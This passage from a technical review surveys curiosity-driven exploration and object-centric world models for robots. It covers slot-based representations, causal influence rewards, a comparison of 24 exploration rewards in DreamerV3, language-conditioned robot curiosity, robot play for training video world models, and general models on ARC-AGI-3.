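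where aᵢₖ is the similarity between the patch and the slot. With two slots and similarities of 2 and 0, the patch gives 88% of its weight to the first. Each slot then updates itself from the weighted average of its patches, and the competition repeats a few times. In a common version, the network must finally rebuild the picture from the slots alone. It does this most economically if each slot describes one thing, with its own colour, shape and place.

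This procedure uses no information about pushing or solidity, so two boxes of the same colour side by side may share a slot, and a mug with a bold pattern may take up two. It works much better if the patches first pass through a network pre-trained on many other images, because the numbers for a mug's handle then resemble those for its rim, whatever their colours. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025) shows a model of this type that separated the background, the robot and the objects in its scenes.

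Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared the predicted images of three world models, which gives an idea of how much pre-training contributes. Their own system, FIOC-WM, forms slots on top of pre-trained image features. DreamerV3 learns from its own images, and DINO-WM uses pre-trained features but has no separate objects. They measured how different each model's predicted images looked from the real ones.

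| World model | Pushing and switching | Kitchen | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.042 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| DINO-WM (pre-trained features) | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| FIOC-WM (pre-trained features and objects) | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.027 |

Pre-trained features alone achieved most of the improvement over DreamerV3. Dividing the scene into objects made little further difference, and in the kitchen it made the results slightly worse. This is only a rough estimate because the three systems also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that FIOC-WM relies on a pre-trained model to discover objects.

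*GOLeWM* (November 2026) shows that, in simple scenes, a network can learn its slots and its world model together from raw images, without pre-training or having to reconstruct the images. One of its tests was PushT, in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Each object's position was easier to read from the slots than from a single code for the whole image, but the slots did not separate the information cleanly. A slot that attended to the disc also carried information about the block's position. The number of slots was fixed for each task, and the paper suggests that pre-trained features may help in richer scenes.

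An agent also needs each slot to follow the same object over time. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) measures the quality of slots over whole videos, because a model that swaps the ball and the box between frames cannot learn how either of them moves. It builds on C-JEPA, a world model that hides some slots during training and predicts them from the others. To predict a hidden ball, the model has to use what nearby objects are doing, which encourages it to learn about collisions. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) applied slots to camera images from a real robot arm and kept each slot on the same thing even when objects moved or left the view. It improved success in all four kinds of task tested, but the model learned from recordings of robot movements that it had not chosen.

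### Detecting which object an action affects

Once an agent has separate objects, it can ask which of them its next command could change. *Causal action influence* answers this with a number for each object j in the current state s:

influence on j = average over commands m of D( P(j′ | s, m), P(j′ | s) )

Here j′ is the next state of the object. P(j′ | s, m) is the prediction for a particular command, and P(j′ | s) is the prediction without knowing which command the agent will choose. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the gripper touches the ball and half of its possible commands would certainly move the ball and the other half would not, the influence is one bit. If the gripper is half a metre away, the prediction for the ball is the same for every command, and the influence is zero.

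Influence is zero for both the fan and the glued mug at any distance, however hard the fan is to predict. Influence is related to empowerment but is computed for one object at a time, using the commands that the agent would actually try instead of searching for the best possible mix of them. Unlike uncertainty, it does not shrink once the agent understands the object.

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used causal influence to teach a four-legged robot to push a box with its body. The robot already had a program for walking, and a new policy learned to choose its speed and direction. The system estimated the influence by sampling 64 possible velocities and predicting where each would leave the box. The predictions combined a hand-written rule with a learned correction. Under the rule, if the robot is close to the box and moving towards it, the box moves away at the component of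 the robot's velocity in the direction of the box. For example, a robot that walks at 0.5 metres per second at an angle of 60° to the direction of the box would push it at 0.25 metres per second. The learned correction covers effects such as friction and collisions with walls.

The robot's reward combined influence on the box, success at reaching a target position and a term for smooth commands. In simulation, this approach needed less experience than the methods Yuan and colleagues compared it with, and the policy then worked on a real robot without further training. The robot had a set task as well as curiosity, and the system received the positions of the robot, the box and any walls. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding influence can lead a robot to the right part of a scene when success alone is too rare to guide it.

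FIOC-WM extends the idea to influence between objects. For each object, it separates properties that stay constant, such as colour and mass, from those that change, such as position and speed. An object's next state then depends on its own motion and on the few objects that are acting on it at that moment:

next state of i = own motion(i, m) + sum over objects j acting on i of effect(i, j)

A model can decide whether j is acting on i by learning an on-off switch for each pair, or by comparing predictions of i made with and without information about j. When the box rolls up against the ball on a toy cart, including the box's position improves the prediction for the ball. While the two are apart, the box's position makes no difference, so the model can leave it out.

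FIOC-WM uses these links as goals. To move a kettle to a stove, it first plans to bring the arm into contact with the kettle and then the kettle into contact with the stove. It succeeded in 81% of attempts on a set of simulated household tasks. Success fell to 63% when Feng and colleagues made every object permanently linked to every other, and to 64% when the world model learned from random movements instead of those of trained policies. On tasks that required new combinations, success fell from 70% to 52% with permanent links and to 48% with random movements. The quality of the experience mattered about as much as the structure of the model, and in this case the designers had arranged the experience.

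### Whether a built-in preference still allows discovery

These systems differ in how much of the answer their designers supplied.

| System | What the designers supplied about objects | What the system had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Natale and colleagues | A finder of coloured blobs, a grasp, and an object in the hand | Which blobs belong to one object |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | The position, orientation and speed of every object | How objects move when something touches them |
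| Iten and colleagues | Separate touch readings and extra weight on them | How to reach objects and what contact feels like |
| Zarifis and colleagues | Nothing, apart from the order of the scenes | How to encode images and predict the effects of movement |
| Yuan and colleagues | The positions of robot and box, and a rule for pushing | Corrections to the rule, and where to push |
| Feng and colleagues | Image features that already help to separate objects | Which objects affect one another, and when |

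A preference can guide an agent's exploration without specifying what the agent will find. TACEX never rewarded its gripper for grasping or lifting, but the gripper came to grasp objects by searching for uncertain touch readings. Sancaktar and colleagues made a similar argument for dividing the world into objects, citing evidence that infants have innate biases that direct their attention to informative features. On this view, a robot with no preferences learns slowly and is a poor model of a baby.

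One way to judge such a claim is to imagine a different world while keeping the designers' contribution the same. If someone glued down the ball and freed the mug, an arm that is curious about touch would learn that the ball stays put and the mug moves, without needing a different preference. But before the walking robot has touched any box, its rule for pushing already predicts that a pushed box will slide away. If the box were glued down, the learned correction would have to cancel the rule.

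One argument against counting this as discovery is that a preference for certain sensors can almost determine the result. The touch sensors in TACEX are on the fingers of a gripper, and their readings vary most when the gripper closes on something. If designers put all the weight on those readings, they can expect the arm to start grasping. In the experiments, the weights determined whether the agent engaged with the object at all, so the designers chose whether it would seek contact, while the agent discovered how to make contact and what followed from it.

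Pre-trained vision raises a harder problem because it already provides some of what the agent was meant to learn by pushing, namely which parts of a scene are separate objects. A network trained on a large collection of images can usually outline a mug that the arm has never touched. It can still be wrong about two boxes that stand together or a mug stuck to a tray, and a push can correct it. An agent that treated these outlines as guesses and tested them by pushing would still be discovering objects, with far fewer pushes than Agrawal and colleagues' robot needed.

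An agent could also learn to prefer touch from its own experience. Touch readings stay at zero for long stretches and then change abruptly in response to some commands but not others, so Pierce and Kuipers's method of grouping sensors could separate them from camera pixels. The agent could then give more weight in its reward to whichever group of sensors it was learning to predict fastest. This reward would depend only on the structure of the signals, as Oudeyer and Kaplan required of an intrinsic reward.

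## Testing what was learned on tasks

A robot arm that has played with a ball for hours may still have learned nothing that helps it put the ball in a drawer. Zero-shot and few-shot tests can show whether it has learned anything useful for such a task. How to interpret the result depends on what the agent is allowed to keep from its exploration.

If an agent keeps only the transitions it recorded while exploring, its performance on a task shows whether curiosity led it to useful situations. Sancaktar et al. and Iten et al. tested their agents this way, training new policies on old recordings. An agent that also keeps its world model can plan for a task it has never tried, so its performance also depends on how much the model learned from the recordings. Keeping the exploration policy makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent that ran around while exploring has a head start on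 a running task, regardless of what it knows about the world.

### Twenty-four rewards on one world model

Earlier comparisons covered fewer rewards and often used different learning algorithms, so a good score could come from the reward or the algorithm. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues tested 24 rewards with the same world model, DreamerV3. Nine were based on curiosity, four on entropy and eleven on competency. Each agent followed the same cycle as Plan2Explore and trained its exploration policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

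They also compared three ways for the world model to learn its latent representation. In standard DreamerV3, the model has to rebuild the current observation from its code. In a version called NE-Dreamer, it has to predict the encoder's output for the next observation instead. In R2-Dreamer, it has to match the encoder's output for the current one. Without rebuilding, the encoder could give every observation the same code, the problem that Ivashkov and colleagues solved with an inverse model. NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer avoid it by minimising a different error:

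error = sum over i of (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 × (sum over all i ≠ j of Cᵢⱼ²)

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over many moments, between number i in the model's list and number j in the encoder's list. The first part requires each number to rise and fall with its counterpart, and the second discourages two numbers from carrying the same information. Suppose each list has two numbers. If the lists match perfectly and the two numbers in each are independent, the error is 0. If both numbers carry the same information, all four correlations are 1 and the error is 0.001. If every observation gets the same code, the correlations are 0 because nothing varies, and the error is 2.

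The main tests differed in what the agent sensed and how long it explored.

| Test | Sensory input | Free exploration | Tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks with simulated bodies | Joint readings | 1 million steps | 25 tasks |
| A simulated walker | Joint readings or camera images | 1 million steps | Standing, walking and running |
| Craftax | Images | 5 million steps | Scoring in the game |

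Craftax is a faster version of Crafter, the game of collecting materials and making tools in which Ji and colleagues tested their agent. Its commands carry out whole operations, such as gathering or crafting, so the agent does not have to learn how to move a body.

The zero-shot agents practised their tasks only inside the world model, guided by rewards that a separate network had learned to predict during exploration. This works only if exploration has produced examples of success. If an agent never makes a stone pickaxe while exploring, for instance, the network has no example of the reward for making one.

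### Scores without practice

Many of the agents that learned from joint readings matched an agent trained with the task's reward. Ensemble disagreement, conditional information gain and Never Give Up were among the best and reached similar scores. In Craftax, the best combination of reward and representation reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did particularly well there, while many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random commands.

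Exploration also prepared agents well for controlling the walker from images, so the use of images alone does not explain the lower scores in Craftax. Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to the game's structure. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to remember what it has done and plan far ahead. A walking body also obeys regular physics that the model can exploit.

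The best way to learn a representation also varied. Reconstructing the observation worked best in Craftax with curiosity and entropy rewards, and in the walker tasks with images. When the walker used joint readings instead, R2-Dreamer could support strong transfer from one task to others. Competency rewards did better in Craftax without reconstruction but were still weak.

Keller and colleagues compared the three families by ranking all 24 rewards in six settings, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. They then averaged the scores of the four best rewards in each family, using the representation that suited that family best. Curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. They chose the rewards and representations from the same results that they averaged, which favours the larger families, because curiosity had nine rewards to choose from and entropy had only four.

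Keller and colleagues also tested agents that controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. After a million steps of exploration, the agents were tested on six tasks, including moving a kettle, flipping a light switch and sliding a cabinet door. An agent rewarded by random network distillation opened the microwave in every attempt. No agent opened the hinged cabinet with any of the 24 rewards, and only one reward led to any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. The agents had run on different versions of the software, so this test does not reliably rank the rewards.

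### Scores after a little practice

For the few-shot test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the recorded experience but discarded the policy. They trained a new policy briefly inside the unchanged world model, then in the real environment, where they also trained the world model on the new experience.

After 500,000 steps of Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. Without exploring first, an agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, or about six times as much practice.

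This calculation leaves out the five million steps of exploration. Exploration saved about 2.6 million steps of practice on this task, so the agent used more steps in total than it would have by learning the task directly. Exploration would reduce the total only if it saved as much on at least two such tasks. The saving is approximate because Keller and colleagues tested the two agents slightly differently. The exploring agent always chose its preferred command, while the new agent's learning curve included random variation.

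They suggest that Never Give Up did well because its combination of episode and lifetime novelty adds to the memory in the world model. However, their version had a much shorter memory than the original, since during imagined practice it could compare a state only with earlier states in the same 15-step sequence. The result therefore does not show that remembering a whole episode helped.

No curiosity reward was best in every case. For a walker that sensed its joints, the reward based on prediction error in features learned by an inverse model most reduced the practice needed, while random network distillation gave the highest score after 200,000 steps. Both rewards worked best with R2-Dreamer.

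### Simple and elaborate rewards

Many of the 24 rewards are extensions of simpler ones. To see whether the additions helped, Keller and colleagues averaged the benefit of exploration over nine few-shot settings, which combined the three representations with the walker's joint readings, the walker's images and Craftax. They calculated the benefit as

gain = 100 × (score after exploration − score from scratch) / score of a task-trained agent

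If a task-trained agent scores 500, an agent that explored first scores 300, and an agent that started from scratch scores 200, the gain from exploring first is 100 points, or 20% of the task-trained agent's score.

| Reward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own code | 17.7 |
| Prediction error in features learned by an inverse model | 12.8 |
| Mismatch between codes for an action and for a later state (C-TeC) | 0.8 |
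| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 |
| Disagreement between models that also predict randomness (MAX) | 18.0 |
| Conditional information gain | 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 |
| Never Give Up, which adds novelty within an episode | 23.8 |
| Distance from similar past states | −1.7 |
| The same idea with learned categories (Proto-RL) | 25.8 |

More elaborate versions of prediction error and disagreement did worse than the simple ones. Adding novelty within an episode to random network distillation helped a little. The largest improvement came from learning categories for an entropy reward. That method had the highest average in the table, although curiosity was the strongest family overall.

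These settings contained no noisy TV, so there was little use for an inverse model, which protects an agent from irrelevant noise. Conditional information gain had beaten ordinary disagreement in the grid worlds of Joseph and colleagues, which were noisy. The simple rewards in this comparison were also not quite as simple as in earlier work, because they used the representation that DreamerV3 had already learned. Keller and colleagues note that the versions differ in settings and features as well as complexity. For example, they used a smaller network for MAX than its inventors did.

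### Why rewards for control did badly

Competency rewards fell behind mainly when agents had to learn from images. Keller and colleagues suspect that these rewards depend on estimates of mutual information that become unreliable when there are many sensory values. Two features of the test may also have contributed.

Skill-discovery rewards produce skills as well as experience, but the test used only the experience. The new task policies could not use the skills, and the world model could not represent which skill was running. An agent that had learned to kick a ball in eight directions would have to relearn how to kick it. Keller and colleagues used this design so that all 24 rewards would share the same world model, and they acknowledge that planning with learned skills might have an advantage in long tasks.

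The other is that they had to approximate empowerment. Its definition requires a search for the mix of commands that gives the agent the most control, and two of their four versions skipped this search. Their estimates also looked only one command ahead. In the grid world of Klyubin and colleagues, a movable box adds to an agent's options only after at least two steps, so an agent that looked one step ahead would find no advantage in standing next to it. The poor scores are therefore stronger evidence against these particular estimates than against control as a motive.

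### When practice in imagination does harm

A task policy can practise inside a world model without using any real experience. Keller and colleagues tested how the amount of this practice affects performance by giving the policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the model before it practised in the real environment. For the walker that learned from images, more updates improved both the zero-shot score and the score after real practice.

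In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave better zero-shot scores than 5,000 but worse scores after real practice. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot scores stopped improving and the scores after practice fell much further. The comparison is imperfect because the policies with 500,000 updates came from the exploration phase, while the others started from scratch.

Keller and colleagues think the world model predicts familiar situations well but poorly represents the steps needed for further progress. Long practice then ties the policy more closely to what the model already covers. For example, if the arm's model has only recorded unlocked drawers, more imagined practice will make the arm better at pulling and less likely to try anything else when a drawer is locked.

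### What task scores leave out

A high score shows that the world model and the recordings contain enough to learn the task, but not how the model represents the scene. Keller and colleagues did not test whether their models stored objects separately, recognised an object when it reappeared, or distinguished the agent's body from its surroundings. A Craftax agent could learn to collect wood by predicting that a certain command in front of a certain pattern raises a number, without representing a tree as an object that stays in place when the agent walks away.

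Ivashkov and colleagues' probes, or Le Hir and colleagues' swaps and merges of proto-objects, could answer such questions. The tests with joint readings also skip the earliest stage of discovery, because the agent receives a short list of quantities that the designers know are relevant. All the experiments took place in simulation. Keller and colleagues propose extending the work to household robots and touch, and testing whether exploration in simulation helps real robots learn faster.

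### Curiosity while learning a task

Curiosity can also speed up learning when the agent has a task from the start. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained a simulated robot to carry out commands such as "push red cube". The robot resembled a small truck crane, with two driven wheels and a two-jointed arm. It received input from a 16-by-16-pixel camera that also measured distance, 16 touch sensors, and its arm joints.

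Their method builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts so as to minimise quantities called free energy. The robot's forward model keeps a hidden state z, its summary of what is going on. Let p be the model's estimate of z just before a new sensation and q its estimate just after. The forward model learns by minimising the free energy

F = D(q, p) − (accuracy in predicting the next sensation)

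where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that also appears in causal action influence. The robot learns its movements by minimising a different quantity, the *expected free energy*:

G = −η × D(q, p) − r − α × H

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command, H is the randomness of the robot's movements, and η and α are weights. Minimising G means seeking a large D, the curiosity term, so the robot gets a reward for sensations that change its estimate of what is going on.

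If z is a single number and both estimates are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, D is half the squared distance between their centres. If the model predicts 0 and the sensation moves the estimate to 2, D is 2. If the model later learns to predict 1.8 in that situation, D falls to 0.02 and the reward almost disappears. D appears in F and G with opposite signs, so the robot seeks out surprises, which its forward model learns to remove.

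D measures what a sensation reveals about the present state, whereas the information gain described earlier concerned the rules of the world. In the experiment, two objects appeared in random places in each attempt, so looking to find them could earn a reward every time, however well the robot knew the rules. A screen of random pictures should earn less, because the forward model becomes more accurate only by storing what helps predict the next sensation, and one random picture doesn't help predict the next.

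The commands combined six verbs, six colours and five shapes, which makes 180 sentences. Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of them and tested them on the other 120. Each attempt lasted up to 30 steps, and each robot made 60,000 attempts.

| Training | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|
| No curiosity, 60,000 attempts | 41% |
| Curiosity about every sense, 60,000 attempts | 85.1% |
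| No curiosity, 120,000 attempts | 80.8% |

Curiosity roughly halved the number of attempts needed, but robots without it could reach a similar level. They still had a reward for random movement.

Robots did best when they were curious about a tutor's voice as well as sight, touch and their own joints. Those curious only about the other senses did worse, but still better than robots with no curiosity. The voice named whichever listed goal the robot had just achieved, even if it was the wrong one. Since the voice spoke only when the robot had done something on the list, curiosity about it drew the robot towards the actions that the commands required. As with the touch readings in Iten and colleagues' system, the designers' choice of senses helped determine what the robot practised.

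The robots succeeded with the trained commands first and with new combinations later. The range of words mattered greatly. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and again a third of the sentences used for training, the success rate on untrained sentences was only 29%. Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" required the robot to be near the green pole, and the command to be near the green pole required it to watch the magenta pillar. Nine of ten robots first got these commands right, then got worse as they learned the general pattern, and then improved again. Children follow a similar course when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. By the end, the robots' average success rate on the swapped commands was only 51%, with individual robots ranging from 5% to 90%.

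### A robot arm that plays overnight

Making millions of attempts is impractical for a real robot, and someone has to pick up whatever it pushes off the table. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this work by having a general vision-language model set tasks for a real robot arm. The model took an image of the table and wrote a short instruction, such as to put the carrot in the bowl. A controller called π₀.₅, a later version of the one in Iten and colleagues' experiments, turned the instruction into movements. If an object was near the edge of the work area, the instruction was to move it back towards the centre. The arm could play for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of experience with toys, blocks and a towel.

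Yin and colleagues deliberately varied the instructions. The controller handled ordinary instructions well, but unusual wording often changed its behavior and led to missed grasps, slips and collisions. The researchers wanted these failures because a world model trained only on successful human demonstrations tends to predict success whatever the robot does.

They considered a curiosity reward. In principle, they wrote, the best experience for a world model would come from actions that most reduce its uncertainty. But they found that uncertainty estimates from a changing video model made an unstable reward for a robot in operation. The model would also need frequent updates, and the shifting reward would make the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. They chose varied instructions as a simpler substitute, and acknowledged that the arm collected many similar recordings as a result.

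The world model predicts what three cameras will show after a sequence of movements. Yin and colleagues tested it on more than 500 clips from over 20 robot controllers. The table shows how much the predicted images differ from the real ones, on a scale designed to match human perception. Lower scores are better.

| Training data | Successful attempts | Missed grasps | Slips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
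| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Free play steered by a person, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Robot play, 30 hours, common events first | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.072 |

With equal hours of data, robot play was about as good as human demonstrations for predicting successful attempts and clearly better for predicting failures. More hours improved most results. Training on common events first and rare ones later made little further difference, although Yin and colleagues describe the benefit as substantial.

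They then used the model to predict how well 18 robot controllers would perform. They ran each controller 20 times on the real arm and 50 times inside the model, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.88. Models trained on human data were less accurate and often showed the robot succeeding when the real one had failed. The model trained on free play steered by a person was the worst, perhaps because people moved the arm in ways that the controllers did not.

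Practice inside the model could also improve a controller. Yin and colleagues trained a controller on fewer than ten demonstrations, then let it practise inside the model with a reward for estimated progress. They report that its success rate on the real arm improved by up to 65%, but they compare it in one place with the original controller and in another with practice inside a model trained on human data. They tested each version 20 times. Too much practice made real performance worse because the controller learned to exploit small errors in the model. Keller and colleagues saw a similar decline when agents practised for too long inside their model of Craftax.

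Before play, the video model had learned from a large collection of videos and from robot recordings made by people, and π₀.₅ could grasp and place objects. Play taught the video model what happens when those skills go wrong with particular objects.

### A hand that learns to play from a person

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used free play by people to start the robot's own play, rather than as the main training data for a world model. A person wearing a glove steered a 22-joint robot hand as it turned a cube in its fingers, with no goal. In simulation, this took about 15 minutes. A network learned to imitate the play and then controlled the hand without help. The real hand collected about five hours of experience this way, and a world model learned from the recordings.

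To turn the cube to a chosen orientation, the system samples 1,024 possible movements from the play network, predicts the result of each with the world model, and picks the one that comes closest to the goal at any point:

score of movement i = max over steps k of (match between predicted state k and the goal)

The play network generates movements that usually keep the cube in the hand. It does not need the goal as an input, because the agent uses the world model to find the useful movements. The agent carries out part of the chosen movement and then plans again.

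The table shows how often the cube came within each of three distances of the goal orientation. He and colleagues ran 128 trials in simulation, each starting more than 90° from the goal.

| Controller | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: play network alone | 15.6% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Simulation: imitation of play, labelled with the results reached | 25.8% | 53.9% | 71.9% |
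| Simulation: play network with planning | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% |
| Simulation: policy trained to copy the planner | 40.6% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Real hand: random turning at the same speed | 6.3% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Real hand: play network alone | 20.9% | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Real hand: play network with planning | 68.6% | 90.0% | 97.1% |

The largest improvement came from planning with the world model. The system used 701,000 steps of simulated experience, and a standard reinforcement learning method given the same number of steps almost never succeeded. That method needed 344 million steps, about 490 times as many, to succeed in 86.7% of trials. It was then more precise than the planner, with the same success rate even when only results within 23° counted as successes.

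He and colleagues compared two play networks, one trained to predict a single movement for each situation and the other to sample from the range of movements that people had made. Both imitated the recordings about equally well, but the sampling network covered 84.2% of the possible changes in the cube's orientation, compared with 55.4% for the other. The gap in coverage of the orientations was much smaller (98.8% and 87.6%). Variety matters because a world model has to be trained on many ways of getting from one state to another, and a planner needs several to choose from.

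More play also improved the world model, though with diminishing returns. Its average error in predicting the cube's orientation 50 steps ahead fell from 35.0° after half an hour of real play to 28.4° after five hours. Assuming that the cube would not move gave an error of 38.6°. Planning can still work with such a rough model because the hand follows each plan only briefly before replanning.

He and colleagues say their method beat imitation by 69.6% in the real world, but they did not run the imitation method on the real hand, and that figure matches the simulated results for 34° (91.4% against 53.9%). They call the real-hand results provisional. In the real-hand tests, a camera tracked the cube using tags on its faces, so the system did not have to find the object.

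He and colleagues argue that curiosity rewards are a poor basis for learning to handle objects, because novelty alone does not make a hand keep hold of an object and coordinate its fingers. Iten and colleagues' experiments with touch support part of this argument, but He and colleagues had not yet compared their method with a curious agent. The two approaches could also be combined, using human play as a source of safe movements and curiosity to select among them. The present system's play network selects at random from what people did, regardless of how well the world model already predicts the result.

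### General models in unfamiliar games

General AI models trained on huge amounts of human data can now explore an unfamiliar world and work out how it responds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its reasoning between moves. With the second setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%, also with a special setup. This is a different achievement from learning about a body and objects from raw signals. GPT-6 Astra brought general knowledge from its training to each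 game and wrote down the rules as short symbolic notes. The games have few possible moves, fixed rules without randomness and a definite goal. The table-top arm has to find out what its motor commands do from unlabelled sensor readings, in a world where objects slip and roll.
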